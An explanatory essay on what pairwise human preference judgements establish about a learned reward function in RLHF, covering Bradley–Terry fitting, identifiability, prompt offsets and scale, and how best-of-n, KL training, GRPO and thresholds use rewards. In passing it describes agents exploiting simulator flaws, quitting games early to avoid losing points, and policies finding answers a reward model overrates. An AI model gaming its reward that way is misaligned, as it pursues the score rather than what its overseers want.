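# What pairwise human preference judgements can establish about a reward function

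## What comparisons are and how a reward function is fitted to them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. In its standard form, people called labelers compare two outputs, typically two answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt, and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second neural network, the reward model, to many thousands of these picks, so that it returns a number for any prompt and answer, with higher numbers for better answers. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to write answers that get high numbers.

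In each judgement, a person picks the better of two responses. The reward function fitted to these judgements gives each response a number, which training adds up and averages over prompts. Whether the judgements justify this arithmetic depends on how the function is fitted.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system might do. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), or for a helpful answer. Engineers have still written reward functions by hand, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes some of the results, including agents that exploited flaws in a simulator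 and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The reward can also be inferred from people's demonstrations of the task, but this works only where somebody can do the task well, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. With text, comparing two candidate answers is also often much easier than writing an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out.

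Christiano and colleagues asked labelers for comparisons instead of numerical scores mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To remove human inconsistency, they also ran a test in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the labeler. They fitted the reward model either to the program's comparisons or to its exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robot tasks, but neither method did consistently better on Atari games. They explain the robot result by the scale of the rewards, which varied a great deal in those tasks and made exact totals hard to fit. So part of the advantage of comparisons came from leaving out the scale. But they also note that the relative size of rewards matters for learning in those same tasks, so information about size still has to come from some source.

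In a more recent study of legal work, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write drafts for 30 realistic tasks at three levels of quality by varying its instructions. Practising lawyers then either scored the drafts against a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) or picked the better of two. The picks recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller for individual judgements, with 66.9% correct against 54.2%. This is good evidence that comparisons are a quick way to put drafts in order, but it doesn't show how far apart the drafts are in quality, because the experiment didn't set how much better each level was than the next.

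### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Most later work follows the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. Before using comparisons, they trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts.

Liu and colleagues give a real pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the longer answer. Fitting a reward model uses only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. These don't show whether the labeler cared about the fact, the caveat or the fuller sentence, or how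 much.

Labelers often rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they put all the pairs from each prompt in the same training step. A ranking cannot contain a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), even if the same labeler would have produced one by judging the pairs separately.

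The reward model was the imitation-trained language model with its last layer replaced, so that it output a single number instead of predicting the next word. Fitting it to the South African pair raises the number for the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer. Since the same network scores every answer, this adjustment also shifts the scores of answers no labeler saw, to prompts no labeler read. Reward models are built to score such answers, so their scores go beyond what the labelers' comparisons contain.

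From here on the labelers play no part. The policy receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and the policy's own answers, is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from its starting point, because a policy that moves far enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, does without a separate reward model and puts β · log(π/π_ref) in its place in the fitting step, so that the policy carries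 a reward function implicitly.

The procedure worked well enough to become standard. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time.

### The formula and the loss

To get from picks to numbers, the engineers need an assumption about how reward and choice hang together. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Give each answer a positive strength, and let the chance that it wins be its share of the two strengths combined. Write the strength as exp(r), which is always positive, and the chance that a labeler picks y over y′ becomes

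P(y over y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / ( exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)) )

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y)) gives the more familiar form:

P(y over y′) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) ) )

The odds of picking y are then exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two rewards, the reward gap. If the gap is 0, y wins 50% of the time. It wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 98% with a gap of 4. As Christiano and colleagues note, Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. The difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

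Fitting means choosing r so that the recorded picks come out as probable as possible. For one pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l, the training loss is

loss = −log P(y_w over y_l) = log( 1 + exp( −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ) )

and the total is the average over all pairs. If the reward model starts out indifferent, the loss on the South African pair is 0.69. Once the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 higher, the loss is down to 0.13; had the scores been 2 apart the wrong way round, it would be 2.13. The force of each correction is 1 − P(y_w over y_l), so it fades as the prediction approaches certainty but never quite reaches zero.

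The number of times a pair is judged affects the reward gap fitted to it. If a hundred labelers judge the same pair and 88 pick the same answer, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of 2, where the predicted share matches the observed one. If only one labeler judges the pair, once, a larger gap in favor of the chosen answer always gives a smaller loss. The gap is then limited only by the other comparisons, the limits of the network, and the point at which the engineers stop training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) observes that real preference datasets typically hold just one comparison per pair.

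The formula is also a modelling choice that researchers adjust. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. With this change, the predicted share of choices going to the better output never exceeds 95%.

Only reward gaps enter any of this. Take a reward function r and add to it a constant c(x), which may be different for every prompt. Then

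( r(x, y) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, y′) + c(x) ) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

and every predicted choice, and hence the loss, stays exactly as it was. Rewards of 3 and 1 fit the data no better and no worse than rewards of 103 and 101. The constant c(x) is a prompt offset. Ouyang and colleagues made use of this freedom: before the reinforcement learning stage they shifted all rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Multiplying is a different matter, since doubling every reward doubles the gaps and changes the predicted choices.

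Each term in the loss compares two answers to the same prompt x. No term compares answers to different prompts, because no labeler made such a comparison. In the early experiments by Christiano and colleagues, however, people compared video clips that generally began from different situations.

### From handwriting scales to language models

The idea of deriving a scale from paired choices dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He observed that people do not always judge the same pair the same way. He supposed that the perceived quality of an item, such as a handwriting specimen, fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the share of judgements going each way to work out how far apart two typical values lie. The resulting scale had no natural zero or unit, so he took one specimen as the origin and the spread of its fluctuations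 as the unit.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, using a logistic curve where Thurstone had used a normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the model in the 1920s. Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from preferences to 2011, when two groups independently proposed it as an alternative to learning from numerical rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to deep neural networks. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons of clips a second or two long, made in under an hour. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the approach to train a language model to follow general instructions.

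As of 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others alongside RLHF. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution. In open-ended tasks, a language model can grade the answer against a written rubric and combine the grades into one number. Yang and colleagues say that rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. They also cite work in which training on rubrics improved instruction following more than training on a preference-based reward model did.

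In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a human labeler. The loss is the same, but the reward function is now fitted to the AI judge's choices.

The problem remains with these alternatives. Rubrics often depend on comparisons. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that writes a rubric for each prompt and judges answers by it, with both parts trained to reproduce recorded pairwise preferences. Automatic checking determines whether an answer is right but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out, not how much to reward it.

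### What it means to identify a reward

In statistics, data identify a quantity if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. More data can fix the problems caused by small samples and careless labelers, but not a failure of identification. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to the data it would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, so the data identify the reward only up to changes that leave f(R) the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, prompt offsets are changes of this kind. Such ambiguity may be harmless, depending on how the reward is used.

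An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the possibilities. It adapts a case from Whitfill and Slocum, who compared a dangerous medical error with a spelling mistake and noted that people would identify the better answer nearly every time in both cases.

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | True difference in worth | Labelers who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a medication | Correct | Dangerously wrong | 10 | 95% |
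| A request for a thank-you note | Polished | Plain | 1 | 95% |

Two prompts can produce the same preference shares even when the stakes differ. A wrong answer about a medication can look plausible enough to fool one labeler in twenty, and one labeler in twenty may simply like a plain note. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, made the general point with three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. He spaced them so that 71% of judgements would favour the second over the first, and 71% the third over the second, although the two distances were unequal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, equal shares imply equal reward gaps, so a reward model that fits the table perfectly will show the same gap on both prompts, about 2.9.

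Somebody who says that comparisons "give us a reward function" could mean any of four things.

1. The comparisons establish the order of the answers to one prompt. The correct medication answer ranks above the dangerous one, and the polished note above the plain one.
2. They establish the gaps within one prompt. Add a third medication answer, vague but harmless, and the reward shows whether it lies close to the correct answer or close to the dangerous one.
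3. They establish gaps that are comparable across prompts, so that the medication gap comes out ten times as large as the thank-you gap.
4. They establish a reward that expresses what people value. The correct answer scores high because it is good for the person asking, and not because it is longer or sounds more confident, and this holds for people other than the ones who did the labeling.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next. In the table, the reward model gets both orders right but the ratio between the gaps wrong by a factor of ten, and a test that counts correctly predicted picks would not detect that error. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and did not claim that it aligns a model to values. Within that group, two labelers agreed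 on a comparison about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' judgements predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time.

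## Deciding what the learned reward has to get right

Whether pairwise comparisons establish enough about a reward depends on how the reward will be used. If an engineer only wants a reward model to pick the better of two drafts, errors in the size of the scores don't matter as long as the better draft scores higher. Scores of 103 and 1 lead to the same choice as scores of 3 and 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this point about inferring a reward from a person's behaviour. Any reward that helps a machine imitate the behaviour is good enough for imitation, but a researcher who wants to understand the person needs a reward that matches the person's real aims.

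### Setting the data against the use

Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a test. Alongside f, which gives the data that a reward function would generate, they use a second function, g, which gives whatever the application computes from the reward, such as a trained policy or the choice of an answer. The data are sufficient for the application if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

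In other words, any two rewards that the data cannot tell apart must lead to the same result.

The medication question discussed earlier has three possible answers, one correct, one vague and one dangerous. If the data consist only of their order, rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit as well as rewards of 10, 1 and 0. The ambiguity is harmless if the application only has to pick the best answer, because both sets of rewards favour the correct one. It matters if the application depends on whether the vague answer is nearly as good as the correct one or nearly as bad as the dangerous one, and more data of the same kind won't resolve it.

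Later processing can't settle it either, because anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object. A different kind of data can settle it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources settles something the other leaves open, combining them leaves less open than using either alone.

### What comparisons fix in the ideal case

The theorems concern an agent that moves through a series of situations, taking an action and receiving a reward in each. A whole run is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. For a language model, the prompt is the starting situation and the answer completes the trajectory.

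Suppose labelers compare whole trajectories and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns in place of rewards. Skalse and colleagues call these Boltzmann comparisons and take the labeler's noise level as known. Unlimited data then give the exact share of choices for every pair. If we set the return of one reference trajectory to zero, the return of any other trajectory equals the log-odds that it beats the reference. A trajectory that wins 88% of the time, for example, has a return of about 2. The comparisons therefore fix all returns up to a single constant, the unknown return of the reference.

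This slightly overstates what preference judgements can establish for language models, because the theorem assumes that labelers also compare trajectories with different starting situations. When labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt needs its own reference, so the single constant becomes a separate offset for each prompt.

Returns are also all that such comparisons can determine. Moving reward from one step of a trajectory to another without changing the total doesn't affect any choice. *From r to Q* (2024) applies this to language models by treating every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. Per-token rewards that differ only in this way produce the same preferences and the same best policy, provided the compared answers start from the same prompt. The comparisons therefore can't establish how an answer's reward is divided among its tokens, but training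 a policy doesn't require knowing this.

If labelers always choose the trajectory with the higher return, their comparisons contain less information than comparisons with Boltzmann errors. The better trajectory wins every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the comparisons show only how the trajectories rank. Boltzmann errors also provide information about the size of the gap in return, because they become rarer as the gap grows. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

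How much a preference order leaves undetermined about the reward depends on the environment. In one of their examples, an agent can earn either 1 or 1 + γ at each step, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. Only multiplying both rewards by the same factor preserves this tie, so the order fixes their ratio. When each answer gets one score for the whole text, there are no such sums to compare.

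In a stochastic environment, where the same action can have different outcomes, the learned reward has to capture how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. For example, a delivery robot might have a choice between a main road that always gets it there late and a shortcut that gets it there on time half the time and leaves it stuck the other half. If being on time is worth 10 and being stuck is worth 0, the shortcut averages 5. The main road is therefore better if being late is worth 6, but worse if being late is worth 4. On time beats late and late beats stuck in both cases, so error-free comparisons of finished trips cannot show which route to take. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study are sufficient for computing a best policy, with error-free comparisons as the notable exception.

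They also prove a theorem about fitting a reward in one environment and using it in another. Some data sources, such as an expert's policy, depend only on the average reward of each action over its possible outcomes. With such data, if an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, its average reward there could be any number. Suppose an action succeeds half the time in training. Rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure average 0, as do 101 and −101, or −99 and 99. If the action succeeds 60% of the time in the new environment, the three averages become 0.2, 20.2 and −19.8.

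Comparisons of whole trajectories avoid this version of the problem, because the labeler sees how each trajectory turned out, and success and failure get separate returns. But they still do not constrain the rewards for things that could not happen in training at all. If the new environment consists largely of such things, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the network happens to generalise. For a reward model, the obvious example is a kind of prompt that never came up during labeling.

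The theorems assume unlimited data and labelers who choose exactly according to the formula, so their results are the most that comparisons could establish. The uses of the learned reward below differ in how much of this information they require.

### Picking the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This involves no training. Doubling all the scores or adding a million to each leaves the same answer on top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this into a formula. Let u be the position of an answer's score among all the answers the model might give to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that position. The average quality of the selected answer is

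V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

The scores enter only through their ranks, so a local ranking is all that best-of-n requires.

The ranking has to be right among the highest-scoring answers. When best-of-n uses n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n could do worse than picking at random when the reward model's errors were largest on the worst answers. One of the failing reward models still had a rank accuracy of 0.828. On real answers, failures among the top scores were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

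Rounding can also erase a local ranking. In the experiments of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which stored rewards at low numerical precision, only 6–40% of the scores for a prompt were distinct on average, and ties can only lower the expected rank of the selected answer. The same paper studies methods that estimate how much another answer would improve on the best one so far. These methods use the reward values as well as the ranks, because the decision to keep sampling depends on the size of the expected improvement.

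### Training with a KL penalty

For training with a KL penalty there is an exact formula for the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give it as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

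Let β = 1, and take a prompt with two possible answers that the starting model gives equally often.

| Rewards | Exponentials | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 and 0 | 18.9 and 1 | 95% |
| 1 and 0 | 2.7 and 1 | 73% |
| 7.94 and 5 | 2,807 and 148 | 95% |

The first two rows rank the answers the same way but produce different policies, so a local ranking is not enough to determine the policy here. The third row adds 5 to both rewards in the first row, which multiplies both exponentials and Z(x) by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model also fits a gap of 2.94 when 95% of labelers agree, so with these settings the trained policy gives the better answer exactly as often as labelers picked it.

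Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets have the same best policy. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the data do not determine prompt offsets, and the application tolerates that ambiguity. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) relies on the same match between data and application when it treats a policy's implicit reward as interchangeable with the true one for generating comparisons within a prompt. So if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their comparisons supply what the training formula needs.

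The fitted gaps may not be the right ones to train on, because two rewards that rank answers identically can produce policies of noticeably different quality. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the Bradley–Terry gap between the answers is 2.3, so training with β = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues propose using the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference as the reward instead, which keeps the order the same but reduces the factor to 1.01. When they trained a small language model to be helpful and harmless, the transformed rewards gave substantially better results than the raw ones.

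### When the policy cannot be best on every prompt

The formula above treats each prompt separately. A real policy is one network, and a change that improves its answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The KL penalty also links the prompts. As they note, penalising distance from the starting model is equivalent to limiting that distance, so the policy has to divide a limited amount of change among all its prompts.

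Suppose an engineer must choose between two policies. One answers the medication question correctly and writes a plain thank-you note. The other writes a polished note but gets the medication dangerously wrong. If the true reward gap is 10 on the medication prompt and 1 on the thank-you prompt, the first policy is better by 9 in total. If the learned gap is 2.94 on both prompts, the two policies get the same total learned reward. Doubling the learned rewards on the thank-you prompt would then make the second policy score higher, even though the order of the responses on each prompt stays the same.

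Whitfill and Slocum prove exactly how much of the reward such choices depend on. They take the value of a model to be

U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y)

which adds up, over all prompts, the average reward of the model's answers. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ then rank all possible models the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some function b of the prompt. The offsets b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt, but there is only one a.

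One direction of the proof is short. Every model answers the same prompts, and its answer probabilities add up to 1 on each, so adding b(x) to the reward changes every model's value by the same amount. Multiplying the reward by *a* scales all the values by the same factor. Neither changes which model has the higher value.

The proof of the other direction uses mixtures, which answer as one model with some probability and as another model the rest of the time. Under any reward function, the value of a mixture is the average of the two models' values, weighted by those probabilities. If r₁ and r₂ rank all models alike, some increasing function converts values under r₂ into values under r₁. That function must preserve weighted averages, so its graph is a straight line with some slope a. The same line applies to all models, so every model has the same value under r₁ − a · r₂. Since a model can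 change its answer on one prompt and keep all the others, r₁ − a · r₂ can depend only on the prompt.

If the factor could vary by prompt, a(x) instead of a, every preference within a prompt would stay the same, but preferences between models could reverse. Rankings within a prompt don't determine a(x), which is why Whitfill and Slocum can also prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons always selects the best model.

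Skalse and colleagues similarly prove that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine returns up to one scale factor and one additive constant. The constant is the same for all starting situations because two lotteries can differ in their starting situations, whereas a language model does not choose its prompts.

The formula for U(π) assumes conditions that economists use for choice under uncertainty, with prompts treated as the uncertain states of the world. One condition, independence, requires that if model A is better than model B, then A mixed with some third model is better than B mixed with it in the same proportion. Somebody who judges a model by its worst answer violates this condition, so the theorem does not apply to them. The formula has no separate weights for how common or important a prompt is, so r must include them. If two prompts have the same stakes but one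 comes up a hundred times as often, the gaps in r between the more common prompt's answers must be a hundred times as large.

### Thresholds and normalised rewards

Prompt offsets start to matter when a use compares scores with a fixed number. A company might show users only answers that score above 0, or keep only those answers for further training. Suppose the two medication answers score 4 and 1, and the two thank-you notes score −1 and −4. A threshold of 0 lets the dangerous answer through and blocks the polished note. Subtracting 2 from the medication scores and adding 2 to the others would reverse both decisions, and the new scores would fit the comparisons equally well.

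Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear use of the reward has this problem, including their own logarithm. They solve it by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to each prompt, which cancels the offset. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers from the starting model and use the 85th percentile of their rewards. A score above 0 then means "better than the reference", which comparisons within a prompt can establish. But this standard is relative. If all 64 answers to a medication question are dangerous, the ones above the 85th percentile still score above 0.

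Liu and colleagues describe a general choice between normalising the reward and interpreting only the comparisons and rankings it implies. Setting the overall average reward to zero, as was done for InstructGPT, removes one constant but does not change the differences between prompt offsets.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, normalises within each prompt. It samples a group of answers, takes their rewards r₁ to r_G, and trains on

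Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, observe, adding a constant to all the rewards in a group or multiplying them by a positive factor leaves Aᵢ unchanged. GRPO therefore erases prompt scale along with the prompt offset. In a group of two, the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether the reward gap is 10 or 0.001. Even a perfect global reward, with the medication gap ten times the thank-you gap, would give the same numbers on both prompts.

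In larger groups, the relative distances between rewards for the same prompt still matter. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 become 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, so training makes the middle answer more likely. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, they become 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82, and training makes the middle answer less likely. Vojnovic and Yun show that without the division by the spread, the reward part of the objective matches that of ordinary RLHF. The normalisation is still used with rewards that come from preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each answer by its average preference score against the others in its group, and shows that in the simplest case its method is GRPO applied to that score.

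### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs nothing beyond the right order. Classifiers are often overconfident, they note, and people use them anyway because they pick the right category. In the same way, a reward model need not predict how often labelers choose an answer, as long as it ranks answers reliably. If r̂ is the learned reward and r the true one, they require that

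( r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂) ) · ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) ) > 0

for any two distinct prompt–answer pairs. Then r̂ is an increasing function of r, which they say is sufficient for optimisation by sampling and for contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees a situation and picks one action. On this basis they propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer will win.

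The argument is correct for best-of-n and for any policy that can choose the top answer on every prompt. It is also nearly correct for KL training with a very small β. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of either 2.94 or 1 raises the probability of the better of two initially equally likely answers above 99.99%. At β = 1, the same gaps give only 95% and 73%. Even when β is small, an answer that the starting model almost never writes needs a large gap to become likely.

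The argument fails when the policy has to give up something on one prompt to gain on another. Suppose the dangerous medication answer is worth 0, the correct one 10, the plain note 11 and the polished note 12. A policy that gives the correct answer and the plain note scores 21, while one that gives the dangerous answer and the polished note scores 12. If the values are instead 0, 1, 2 and 12, all four outputs keep their order, both within and across prompts, but the second policy is now better, by 12 to 3.

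| Use of the reward | Changes to the reward that make no difference | Is the right order within each prompt enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n | Any that keep the order within each prompt | Yes |
| Training with a KL penalty | A constant added on each prompt | No |
| Choosing between models that are each better on some prompts | A constant added on each prompt, and one positive factor for all prompts | No |
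| One score threshold for all prompts | Only those that move no score across the threshold | No |
| GRPO, groups of two | Any that keep the order within each prompt | Yes |
| GRPO, larger groups | A constant and a positive factor on each prompt | No |

For setting thresholds, Sun and colleagues' condition is more useful than a local ranking because it also covers answers to different prompts. If the learned reward r̂ is a single increasing function of the true reward r across all prompts, then for any threshold on r there is a threshold on r̂ that accepts the same answers. Finding that threshold requires some judgements of which answers are good enough. Learning the order requires information about how answers to different prompts compare. Standard preference datasets lack this information, and Sun and colleagues tried adding it in their experiments.

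## Working out the size of a preference from how often people choose

Training with a KL penalty and choosing between models both depend on how large the reward gaps are. A single choice shows which answer the labeler preferred but not by how much, so pairwise comparisons show the size of a gap only through how often people choose one answer over the other. Converting that share into a gap requires knowing the curve that links the two, assuming that choices are equally noisy on every prompt, and having a way to estimate the share.

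### From shares to gaps

The Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the reward gap. If a share P of labelers picks y over y′, the gap d between the two answers is therefore

d = log( P / (1 − P) )

A share of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the gap is log 3, or 1.10. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and a gap of 2.94.

The formula comes from a simple account of how people choose. A labeler's impression of an answer is its reward plus a random error, and the labeler picks whichever answer makes the better impression at that moment. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model is the case where the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula.

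The logistic model can be tested because reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each gap is about 1.10, so the gap between A and C must be about 2.20 and A should beat C 90% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three percentages under this model.

The conversion also turns small errors in the share into large errors in the gap when the share is close to 0% or 100%. With n independent labels, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1 / √( n · P · (1 − P) ). For 100 labels, that is 0.20 at a share of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. So when 95 of 100 labelers agree, the gap could plausibly be between 2.0 and 3.8. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward for this reason.

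### Why errors are informative

Labelers make fewer errors as the gap in worth between two answers grows, so their error rate can help estimate the size of the gap. In the medication question, the correct answer is worth 10, the dangerous one is worth 0, and labelers choose the correct one 95% of the time. Each unit of difference in worth then adds 0.294 to the log-odds of choosing the better answer. The correct answer should therefore beat the vague one 57% of the time if the vague one is worth 9, and 93% of the time if it is worth 1. Labelers who never erred would choose the correct answer every time in both cases.

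*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that recovering the underlying utilities from choice frequencies requires many judgements of every pair, all generated by the same utilities. The method does not apply to a crowd of users who each supply perhaps one comparison.

The errors also set the unit of measurement. Suppose the log-odds are d / T, where T, the temperature, measures how noisy the labelers are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap. Either change would lower an accuracy of 90% to 75%. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A gap of 2.94 is therefore 2.94 units of labeler noise, and the choices alone don't show how much benefit to the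 user that represents.

If T is the same everywhere, getting it wrong only multiplies the whole reward function by a single positive factor, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged. It does change the result of training at a fixed β. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids this by fixing the total KL distance the policy may move and letting β adjust, so the factor cancels.

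Noise helps only up to a point, because choices approach 50/50 as T grows. In a small simulated environment, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* worked as well at T = 1.1 as at T = 1, but worse at T = 2.

### When everybody agrees

If every labeler picks the same answer, 1 − P is zero and no finite reward gap fits. Increasing the gap always lowers the loss.

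Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show how an infinite reward gap affects the policy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so an infinite gap drives the losing answer's probability to zero, however large the penalty weight β is.

Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples of them often are, and a sample of one always is. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labelers will all pick it about half the time (51%), and five will all pick it 33% of the time.

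Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a single label can mislead a policy. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, which gives a good estimate of the gap between their rewards, but compares the first with the third only once. That single comparison favours the first option with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and in either case the fitted gap is infinite. So more than a quarter of the time, a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses the third option because of one label out of 1,001.

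In practice, something stops the gap from growing and so determines its final size. If an engineer adds a penalty of (λ/2) · d² to the loss, where d is the gap, the penalized loss for a single label is lowest when 1 / (1 + exp(d)) = λ · d.

| Penalty λ | Fitted gap after one label | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.24 | 99.5% |

The evidence is the same in every row. If instead 100 labelers agree, with their losses summed and λ set to 0.1, the fitted gap is again 5.24. So one unanimous pair can get a much larger gap than another simply because more people judged it.

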